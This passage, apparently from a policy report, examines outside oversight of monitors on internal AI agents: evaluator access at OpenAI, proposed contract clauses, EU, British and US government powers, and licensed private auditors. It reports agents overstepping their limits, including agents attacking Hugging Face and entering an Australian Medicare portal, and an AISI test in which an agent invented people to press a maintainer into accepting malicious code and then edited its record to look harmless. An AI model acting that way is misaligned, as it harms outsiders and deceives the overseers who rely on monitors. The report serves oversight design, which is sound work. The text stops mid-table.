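After Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators.

According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason for the dismissals was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. He leaves open whether they were justified. The three researchers have since focused on the terms OpenAI is offering assessors. All three believe the company is retreating from its promise and that the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over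 small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised access, and nobody had a good answer.

These accounts deal with different questions. OpenAI could be breaking its promise about access, as the researchers say, and still have had good reason to dismiss them. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether the agreement with the evaluators allowed it. If they disclosed trade secrets that had nothing to do with the inquiry, most employers would have acted. If they gave the evaluators relevant evidence before a manager had cleared it, OpenAI punished them for something that embedded evaluation depends on.

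The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. An employee who isn't sure exactly what the rules allow will probably say less than they permit, especially about a colleague's mistake or a manager's decision.

OpenAI's rules for conversations with assessors may add to that caution. Boise State Public Radio reports that Apollo can freely discuss substantive matters only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

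Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This stops assessors from publishing rumors as fact. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a serious alert. To get the statement confirmed, Apollo has to describe it to OpenAI, and if only four people knew about the alert, the company may easily guess who spoke. Apollo is allowed to say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which puts some pressure on the company but doesn't protect the engineer.

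It would be safer to send such claims to the board's committee, which could look for documents without telling the managers involved who raised the matter. Employees could also have a contractual right to discuss safety with an assessor, and the company could discipline them for a disclosure only if it can show that the disclosure was unrelated to the assessment.

### Testing a monitor, reading its alerts or running another one

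Testing the company's monitor is the best established of the three jobs an outsider could do. METR did this at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood did it at OpenAI. Testers found weaknesses at both companies, but they mostly examined the technical system rather than the people who review its alerts.

Outsiders have had only limited access to monitors' findings. Under the November terms, METR gets the monitoring records of one training run, and Apollo gets access to behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. In both cases, the evaluators review selected past records. None of the eight arrangements appears to give an outsider ongoing access to new alerts.

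That would take about one full-time assessor. At 15 minutes each, an outsider could read the 50 or so flagged transcripts that Anthropic's staff review each week in 12.5 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 alerts that the automatic filters had discarded would take another 25 hours. The assessor could then see whether the reviewers had dismissed real problems or the filters had discarded them. An assessor in this position at OpenAI on 27 June might have asked why staff were letting the cybersecurity test continue. But a security tool raised that alert, not the transcript monitor, so the assessor would also need to receive security alerts about agents.

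The third job, running a separate monitor, is almost untried. Goodfire's work comes closest. Its researchers will use the company's own platform to examine the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training, which could reveal problems that a transcript doesn't show. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and the work is partly meant to fix the models. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may do excellent work under these terms, but someone else should judge whether the models it helped to fix are safe.

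METR can search the transcripts of OpenAI's largest training run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed. This is offline monitoring by an outsider, but it covers only one run. A company could allow such monitoring permanently without letting anyone outside interrupt its agents. Each week, the evaluator could use the company's computers to run its own monitor on a random 1% of the week's stored transcripts. If there were 10 million sessions a quarter, it would read 100,000 of them. If the evaluator's monitor found 20 serious cases and the company's own monitor had flagged only 12 of them, the company would learn that it was missing many serious cases without waiting for an accident.

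Only ongoing work is likely to catch problems that develop slowly. In the Hugging Face case, 82 days passed between the first known file that an agent left for others and the break-in. A six-week visit could cover only about half of that period and might miss it entirely.

### Clauses for a credible agreement

The arrangements of 2026 suggest ten clauses that a company and its evaluator should agree on before work starts.

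1. **Access by default.** The evaluator can search any record that the company's own safety staff can search, except for categories the company lists in writing. The Hugging Face investigators at first received only transcripts that OpenAI had selected.
2. **Freedom to follow evidence.** The evaluator can extend its work to another model, team or period when it finds a reason to. The Hugging Face inquiry excluded the events of May, and Apollo reportedly found OpenAI treating its assignment as part of one model's training.
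3. **Protected conversations.** Any employee can speak to the evaluator in private, and the company can't discipline anyone for a disclosure relevant to the assessment. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may speak to, and it dismissed three researchers involved in an outside inquiry after alleging improper sharing.
4. **Visible redactions.** The company can remove only specified kinds of information, and the public report marks each removal and gives the reason. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions to their summary.
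5. **Findings on unreleased models.** The evaluator can publish how such a model behaved without revealing its design. Transluce can't publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models.
6. **No silent exit.** If either side ends the assessment early, the evaluator can announce that fact and the reason. Any company could have disappeared from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* without readers knowing that it had taken part.
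7. **A second test.** The evaluator checks important fixes within a set time, such as 60 days, and publishes how many worked. METR and Redwood have not verified OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring.
8. **Disclosed and fixed payment.** The parties publish the fee, any free computing and their other business together, and the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Accenture may profit from deploying models it assesses, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire.
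9. **A fixed term.** The appointment lasts at least two years, and the company can end it early only for misconduct that the board's safety committee confirms. METR says its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement about what to ask for and what to contest.
10. **Warnings to victims.** If the evaluator learns that an agent entered someone else's system, and the company hasn't warned the owner within 72 hours, the evaluator can do so. OpenAI didn't promptly warn the Australian government about the Medicare portal.

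## What governments can receive, inspect or run themselves

Outside evaluators who work under contract see only what the company has agreed to show them, and the company can decline to renew the contract. A government doesn't need the company's consent if the law gives it access. It can require companies to send it reports and order them to hand over records. It can also test their monitors or run its own monitor on a live feed of their agents' transcripts.

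| What the public body does | Power it needs | Staff it needs | Security it needs | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives reports | A duty on companies to report, with deadlines and penalties | A small office that can read reports and chase missing facts | Confidential storage for a few documents per incident | Exists in the EU and California; starts in New York in January 2027 |
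| Demands records | Power to order specific records and to punish false or incomplete answers | Lawyers, and engineers who can tell when an answer leaves something out | Protected storage for trade secrets and personal data | Exists in the EU for general-purpose models |
| Tests a company's monitor | A right to plant tests and see which ones reach a person | A few specialists for about a month per test | Security clearances, work on the company's own computers, and tight control over the list of weaknesses found | Possible by agreement in Britain and the US; the EU can demand access to models, and perhaps to monitors |
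| Runs a monitor on a live feed | Continuous access to transcripts, with limits on what officials may read, keep and pass on | Engineers for each developer's systems, and reviewers on duty day and night | Protection for a constant stream of secrets from competing companies | Only an idea: no government appears to do it |

Suppose Australia had held each of these powers when an OpenAI agent entered its Medicare portal in June 2026. A reporting duty would still have left the government waiting until OpenAI noticed the entry and decided it had to be reported. A power to demand records would have let officials read the transcript instead of OpenAI's summary, but only once they had a reason to ask for it. Testing OpenAI's monitor that spring might have shown them whether it would notice an agent entering a government site. A live feed could have shown them the entry on the day it happened, if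 it included that agent's session and somebody recognised what the agent was doing.

Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop an AI system would be based. This falls between these powers and a live feed, since officials could use it to inspect transcripts or test a monitor without receiving every session as it happens.

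### Three steps for choosing an auditor

Even a government with all these powers could leave some of the work to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for dividing the work between the two. The paper studies how nine industries organise their audits: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online platforms case is European and the rest are American. Its definition of an audit includes monitoring.

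They divide every audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, because different organisations can do each part. They then choose the auditors in three steps:

1. **Judge how critical the audit is.** An audit is critical if the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the information involved is sensitive. Critical audits need a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
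2. **Ask who can do it efficiently.** This depends on who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access. A large number of routine audits favours private firms.
3. **Match the auditor to the work.** Public bodies answer to the public and can obtain security clearances, but they are slow to add staff. Auditors whom the company selects are more flexible, but may be lenient because they want the company to select them again. The company's own auditors know the product best and have the least independence.

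In aviation, public bodies take a large part in developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. For radio devices, which are numerous and much less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks the auditors.

The study describes how governments have divided the work, but the researchers say they did not measure how well each arrangement performs. If regulators in one of the nine industries were doing a poor job, the method would still treat their arrangement as a model. The method is more useful for spotting an odd choice, such as letting companies select the auditors for a dangerous and secretive technology, than for proving that a choice is right.

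Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in testing advanced AI models for critical risks when the tests require inside access. Private firms under public supervision could handle most audits of security and company governance, as well as standard tests that need only a public interface.

### Applying the method to monitors

Checking a monitor on internal agents seems critical on all four counts. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents can harm outsiders. Nobody knows how often they misbehave, and METR and Redwood Research needed three weeks inside OpenAI to examine one company's system. The transcripts and any list of the monitor's gaps are also sensitive. By this reasoning, someone the company didn't choose should judge whether the monitor works.

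Efficiency is a reason for developers to run the monitors themselves. A large developer's agents produce millions of transcripts a week, and the company already has the computers, the access and the staff who know what its agents are allowed to do. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so the number of audits is small enough for a public body to manage.

The best arrangement is therefore for the developer to run its own monitor and for a public body to test that monitor. The two could design the planted tests together, though the public body should write some alone and keep their timing secret. In nuclear cybersecurity, the closest of the nine cases, the plant's staff and the regulator both collect evidence, and the regulator judges it. Simpler checks, such as recounting an AI company's sessions from its servers' usage records, resemble an accounting audit, and a private firm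 could do them.

### How many officials would this take?

To estimate how many auditors a government would need, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public auditing staff in each industry by that industry's revenue. They multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American generative AI industry in 2024. Aviation, for example, has about 29 public auditors per billion dollars of revenue, which would mean about 720 for AI.

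| Industry | Public auditing staff in the US | Equivalent for a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Securities ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

They conclude that a country like the US would need hundreds of auditors if AI stays as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as they expect. They call their numbers rough. The nuclear figure is especially fragile because it rests on only 36 staff and an implied market of about half a billion dollars, and a small error in either would shift the result by hundreds. Scaling by revenue also means that if the industry's revenue quadrupled, the estimate for aviation-style oversight would rise to between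 2,400 and 3,600 people, even if there were no more developers to inspect.

The EU AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has far fewer staff than the nuclear and aviation comparisons suggest. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

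That may still be enough to test monitors. Stein and colleagues also estimated staffing for individual tasks, of which a cybersecurity audit is the most similar to testing monitors. At the high end, an audit would take nine people a month, with five collecting evidence, three judging it and one managing the project. Testing ten developers twice a year would therefore take 180 person-months, or 15 full-time staff. Testing the models themselves for dangerous abilities is much more labour-intensive, at 10 to 100 people for a month for each kind of test.

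### What the EU can demand since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. These powers let it demand information, require access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. According to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), fines for failings such as inadequate safeguards can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

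The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve for when those discussions aren't enough.

The European Commission's formal right of access is broad. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can include a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to every level of access the developer's own employees have. Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and then offered less, whereas the Commission can set a deadline for a developer to provide access. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission gets it only after deciding to evaluate a particular model, so it is not continuous.

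The Commission can also order a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the Commission's evaluators are doing, which would help keep a test secret. When testing a monitor, though, the evaluators would have to leave on the logs that the monitor reads.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their ownership, their management and any contracts with AI developers over at least the past 12 months. Those rules would count against a firm such as Accenture, which Anthropic pays, even if the firm were evaluating a different developer. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence so far points to a breach of the Act.

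It is less clear whether these powers cover monitors on internal agents. The regulation concerns access to a general-purpose model, but a monitor is separate software that often runs on a different model. The Commission could argue that it needs to see the monitor to judge whether the developer is controlling the model's risks. The developer could reply that the monitor isn't part of the model, or that the monitored model isn't on the European market yet. The Commission could avoid this argument by naming internal monitors and their records in its rules.

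### The first binding requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models once they are on the market. The other covered companies' compliance with copyright rules and the data they had trained their models on. The requests are legally binding, and a company risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

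Accounts differ on how many companies the Commission questioned. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that it wrote to more than 30 in all, while Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright questions alone. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright ones. She confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among the recipients. The Commission also sent companies guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

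If Mondaq's summary is complete, the monitoring questions left out developers' cybersecurity tests, where the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's break-ins happened. A second request could cover how many such sessions each company ran, what share its monitor read, and how many planted tests reached a person. Companies have so far published little of this voluntarily, but they would be answering the request under threat of a fine.

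The Commission learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents shortly before the public did. A Commission official said on 31 July that each company had informed it privately (Foo, 2026). Another official said the incidents showed the importance of monitoring "by the developers", so the Commission seems to want companies to run the monitors under its supervision. When reporters later asked what the companies had said, the Commission's spokesman gave no details.

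### What Britain and the US can do by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have more experience testing frontier models than most public bodies, but they rely on developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both bodies as voluntary. By May 2026, according to Perez, the American programme also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI.

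Government testers can get extensive access when developers cooperate. AISI can switch off a developer's safety filters to test what a model can do without them. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that developers have provided deep access to their systems. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, says that work by AISI and CAISI led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI also has a Control Red Team that tests monitors for frontier AI. It published an article on this on 23 July 2026, which is listed in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

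Under a voluntary agreement, though, a developer can refuse to hand over a transcript or let the testers see a particular model. If the testers insist, they may lose access to the next model, much as METR could. American law does little to help them. Perez notes that the executive order on frontier AI signed in June 2026 expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. He also finds that state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures but don't give officials power to interrupt a running system.

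OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* proposes that the federal government lead testing of the most advanced systems and that lawmakers strengthen CAISI. OpenAI has an interest in this because it also wants a single national set of rules. But the proposal makes practical sense, since no state could easily match a federal agency's expertise or security clearances. CAISI would benefit most from a right to see records that a developer would rather not show.

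### Nineteen actions in a British government test

AISI's experience in July 2026 suggests that a public body would not necessarily run a monitor better than a company. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

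AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. No agent broke out of its sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

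Seventeen of the actions came from agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos runs went wrong, about one in five, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the true difference between the models could be much smaller.

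The actions began on 25 July, but staff did not notice them until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the detection and stopped every run within an hour. At OpenAI that month, responders took more than five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests behind the Hugging Face attack.

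AISI had no monitor that watched the test as it ran. The workload would have been small, since 122 runs is a tiny fraction of what a developer's monitor reads every hour. AISI also had the expertise, having published its article on testing other people's monitors two days before the first of these actions. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding real-time monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions, restricting internet access and searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

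Two outside experts thought the omission was serious. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called the experiment good science and praised AISI for disclosing what happened, but thought a purpose-built monitor should have been running from the start.

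A public operator also needs someone to check it. AISI published its account about a week after the alert, warned GitHub and other affected parties, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. That compares well with OpenAI's handling of the Medicare portal. But AISI chose what to publish and was still settling the scope of the review with METR, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face inquiry. AISI also declined Scientific American's interview requests. A law that lets a government run monitors should therefore require public bodies to report their own incidents too.

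### Arguments over a government live feed

The case for a live feed is that without one, a government learns mostly what companies decide to tell it, and when. The Commission heard about the July incidents from the companies themselves, and Australia waited months to hear about its Medicare portal. Even an honest company may describe an event as favorably as it can. If officials could read transcripts as they arrived, they could form their own view before the company settled on an explanation.

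A government feed drawn from the sessions that companies were already monitoring would have shown officials nothing in the cases that make a feed sound most attractive. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover the runs in which agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's security tests ran without its usual monitoring. Officials would first have needed an independent count of sessions to discover which ones were missing, and a government can obtain that count without a feed.

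Whether a feed would amount to surveillance depends mainly on whose sessions it includes. Customers tell chatbots about their health, their politics and their legal troubles, and a state that read those conversations could use them against its critics. Transcripts of a developer's internal agents contain far less personal information, though employees could still reasonably object to officials reading their work. A law could limit the feed to internal agents. Once the connection existed, though, extending it to customers would be technically easy, so the law should require the legislature to vote again before any extension.

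A feed would also be a valuable target for thieves. A foreign intelligence service that broke into the government's system might get every developer's secrets at once, instead of only one developer's. The government could reduce this risk by running its monitor on each company's own computers and taking away only the findings, but the company's engineers might then be able to see what the monitor looks for. That matters more if officials suspect the company itself than if they are trying to catch AI agents misbehaving.

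Expertise is a harder problem than headcount. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five people, which any government could afford. But the most capable monitors tend to run on the most capable models, which the developers own. A government would have to rent its monitor from a company it was watching, borrow one from that company's competitor, or accept a weaker one. Its reviewers would also need to know what each company permits its agents to do. Otherwise they would raise false alarms about ordinary work, or dismiss real problems by assuming somebody had approved the action.

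Political misuse is the most serious objection, and an episode in June 2026 shows why. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it had satisfied the government. Perez writes that officials cited a demonstrated way to bypass the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. The order may have been justified, and nothing in his account shows a political motive, but nobody outside the government could check its reasons.

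With a live feed of flagged transcripts, officials who wanted to punish a company could nearly always find a reason. Monitors flag so many transcripts that an official could pick the three most alarming ones from a company that had criticised the government and ignore worse ones from a company that had supported it. Officials could also pass on what they learned about unreleased products. To prevent these abuses, a law would need to apply the same thresholds to every developer, require written reasons for any action and let a court see the underlying transcripts. It should also require someone outside the agency to keep a record of every transcript officials open.

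For now, the objections to a full feed outweigh its benefits, because a government can get most of those benefits by demanding records and running surprise tests. These methods are slower, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems in under 13 hours, too quickly for an authority to help by sending a letter with a two-week deadline.

A much narrower feed could recover some of that speed. When a monitor graded an internal alert as severe, the company's software would automatically send the authority the time, the type of behaviour and a case number, but no transcript. The authority could then call the company, ask whether anyone outside was at risk and order it to keep the records. The invented company in the sample disclosure confirmed two severe cases in a quarter. If ten developers each had that many, the authority would receive about 20 genuine notices a quarter,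 plus some false alarms. A company could reduce the number of notices by grading its alerts leniently. The authority could detect this by planting severe cases in the company's systems and counting how many of them produced notices.

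## Licensed private auditors and who pays them

A government can also leave most of the checking to private organisations and control which ones may do it. Under several American proposals, the state would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AI developers would choose among them, much as companies choose an accounting firm.

### What the state, the auditor and the developer would each do

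*Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and a co-author at Anthropic, proposes that developers be required to buy oversight from private regulators, which the government would license and hold to its safety standards. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls his version "private governance". Developers could choose whether to seek certification, which would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. The non-profit Fathom turned private governance into model legislation.

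The state would set the required outcome, and the independent verification organisation (IVO) would decide how to test for it. For monitors, a law might require developers to find out about nearly all serious misbehaviour by their agents within a day. One IVO might plant hundreds of tests, while another might recount sessions and read random samples. The developer would pick an IVO and pay it, and a public authority could withdraw the licence of an IVO that did poor work.

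Supporters argue that officials understand AI less well than the people who build it, and that a testing method written into law would soon become outdated. Ball also compares the idea to financial auditing in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, where he imagines a law that requires companies such as Walmart to publish their income but provides no auditors to check the figure. He argues that AI developers are in a similar position because nobody verifies that they follow the safety plans they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a related case for private auditors with deep access to non-public information.

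Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for compulsory verification of catastrophic risks, including loss of control over AI, and voluntary verification for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better. Monitors on internal agents guard largely against loss of control, so they fall under compulsory verification, where Fathom is less sure that competition helps.

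### Developers hiring their own referees

The best-developed objection comes from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues in five steps:

1. The developer chooses the IVO and pays it.
2. The IVO wants the developer to hire it again, so it has a reason to grade gently.
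3. A developer that dislikes one IVO's grades can move to a more lenient one. Competition therefore rewards leniency.
4. If the certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, the developer will do whatever earns the certificate and has less reason to reduce other risks.
5. The state could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. But to recognise leniency, it would need the expertise whose absence was the reason for using IVOs in the first place.

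Weil's main evidence is the failure of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could choose whichever agency was most generous. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, later testified that "a large part of the blame" lay with this arrangement. WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire* describes how issuers let agencies preview the assets behind a new security. An AI developer could similarly ask three IVOs how they would probably grade its monitor, then hire the most encouraging one. A licensing authority could discourage this by requiring IVOs to disclose such conversations.

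The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting, and Andersen ignored signs of fraud. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* adds that research on financial audits finds that auditors with such incentives are systematically biased towards management. This weakens Ball's comparison, but a biased audit of Walmart's income is still better than none, as long as investors know about the bias.

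Supporters of IVOs often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical and other products for the manufacturers that pay it and still has a good reputation. Weil replies that toaster buyers are usually the people a toaster might burn, so they want strict tests, and manufacturers therefore want them too. The victims of an AI agent may have no dealings with its developer. For example, agents in one test attacked Hugging Face, which wasn't a customer in that test and so could hardly have pressed for stricter testing by taking its business elsewhere.

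### Would fear of losing a licence keep auditors honest?

Fathom replies that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risk. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

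That threat outweighs the fear of losing a client only if a lenient auditor is likely enough to be found out. Suppose that a week before a developer launches a new product, an auditor finds that the developer's monitor misses a tenth of the agents' activity and would take three weeks to repair. The auditor charges $5 million a year and hopes to keep this client for four more years, so it has $20 million in future fees at stake. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $4 million on average.

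If the auditor plays down the gap and nobody repeats its work, others will probably discover the gap only after an accident. Suppose the chance of discovery is 2%, and losing its licence would cost the auditor $100 million. Leniency then costs the auditor $2 million on average, half as much as honesty. But if the authority repeats one audit in ten and always finds such gaps, the chance of discovery rises to about 12%, and the average cost of leniency rises to about $12 million, three times the cost of honesty.

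These figures are invented, but they show that Fathom's reply works only if the authority checks some audits itself. That takes expertise, as Weil argues, but fewer staff than he implies. By Stein and colleagues' high-end estimate for a similar audit, testing ten developers' monitors once a year would take seven or eight full-time staff. A government that could repeat monitor tests could therefore do all of them itself, so private auditors would save it little work on this task. They could save it much more on broad reviews of a developer's security and management.

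The threat of revocation is also weaker if few organisations hold licences. If two IVOs served the whole industry, revoking one licence would leave half the developers looking for an auditor and give the other IVO a monopoly. An authority would probably hesitate to do that over one missed gap. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a one-year ban on taking new clients, would be easier to impose and so more credible.

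### One gap under five ways of paying

The auditor in the example would face different pressures if someone else paid it or chose it.

An auditor paid by the developer can write that the monitor "covers most activity and improvements are under way", which would be true and would not delay the launch. Banning fees that depend on the result does not prevent this, because the developer can still hire another firm next year. A five-year appointment that the developer can't end early would remove much of the pressure to please the developer, at least until the final year.

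With a levy, every developer pays into a common fund that pays the auditors. A developer can then no longer cut its auditor's fee, but if it still chooses the auditor, the auditor still risks losing a client. If the developers run the fund together, an auditor may also hesitate to report that all their monitors miss the same kind of activity. A public body would be a safer manager, although it could be slow to increase the budget when audits become harder.

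When the state assigns the auditor, the auditor gains nothing by pleasing the developer. But it may become too cautious, because people will blame it for a missed danger but rarely for an unnecessary delay. It might demand that the developer postpone the launch for three weeks even if the missing tenth consists of agents that correct spelling. Officials could also assign a friendly auditor to a company they like and a hostile one to a critic. Drawing auditors at random from the licensed list would prevent that, if developers could reject an auditor with a real conflict, such as a contract with a competitor.

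An auditor funded by philanthropy doesn't lose a fee if a launch is delayed, so it can plainly report any gap it finds. But its donors can't guarantee it access to a developer's systems, and a developer that dislikes the report can refuse access next time. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has acknowledged that its need for good relations with them affected its work. Donors may also have strong views about AI, which could make alarming findings more welcome than reassuring ones. A legal right of access would help philanthropic auditors more than extra money would.

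Weil prefers a fifth model, in which developers must carry liability insurance and the insurer checks their safety. An insurer that knew about the missing tenth could raise the premium, or refuse to cover damage by unmonitored agents until the developer repaired the monitor. It would want to act before the launch because it would have to pay for any accident afterwards. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL for this reason, and American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars.

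Insurance works less well for extreme risks, as Weil acknowledges. A catastrophe could cost far more than the insurer owns, so the insurer would have no more at stake than an ordinary auditor. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them accountable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Insurers also learn a great deal from claims, but an upload blocked by a firewall leads to no claim. An insurer would need to see the developer's alerts to learn about blocked uploads.

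Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. Funding audits through a levy and assigning auditors at random would take both decisions away from the developer, which none of the American laws and proposals of 2026 clearly does. This arrangement could also work alongside compulsory insurance.

### What the laws and the accord require

California's governor signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). IVOs can charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law sets standards for IVOs, but it doesn't set a safety outcome that the AI must meet or require any developer to hire an IVO.

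SB 813 passed in August, although Weil had written in July that it had failed. The final version leaves out the protection from lawsuits that he had criticised. Under the bill, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. Connecticut is trying out a system with up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Weil says certified companies there get similarly limited help in court.

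The second Californian law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, nobody may sell the audits the law covers without registering. An auditor can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor can therefore write a lenient report and start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

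In July, Illinois became the first state to make audits compulsory, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see all materials it reasonably needs, though the developer can require it to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other.

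That last rule may not stop a firm with other business ties to the developer from auditing it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models, also has an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses. Lawyers could argue over whether this is a "financial interest". California's AB 1405 is clearer, because it covers any business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence.

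The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to have their compliance with their own safety frameworks audited every year. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the IVO would have access to unredacted records at any time. The bill has sponsors from both parties, and according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) it went to House committees on 23 July.

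The September White House accord is only a set of promises. NPR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

| Measure | Must a developer hire an auditor? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who can disqualify the auditor? | Must the auditor examine the monitor itself? |
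|---|---|---|---|---|
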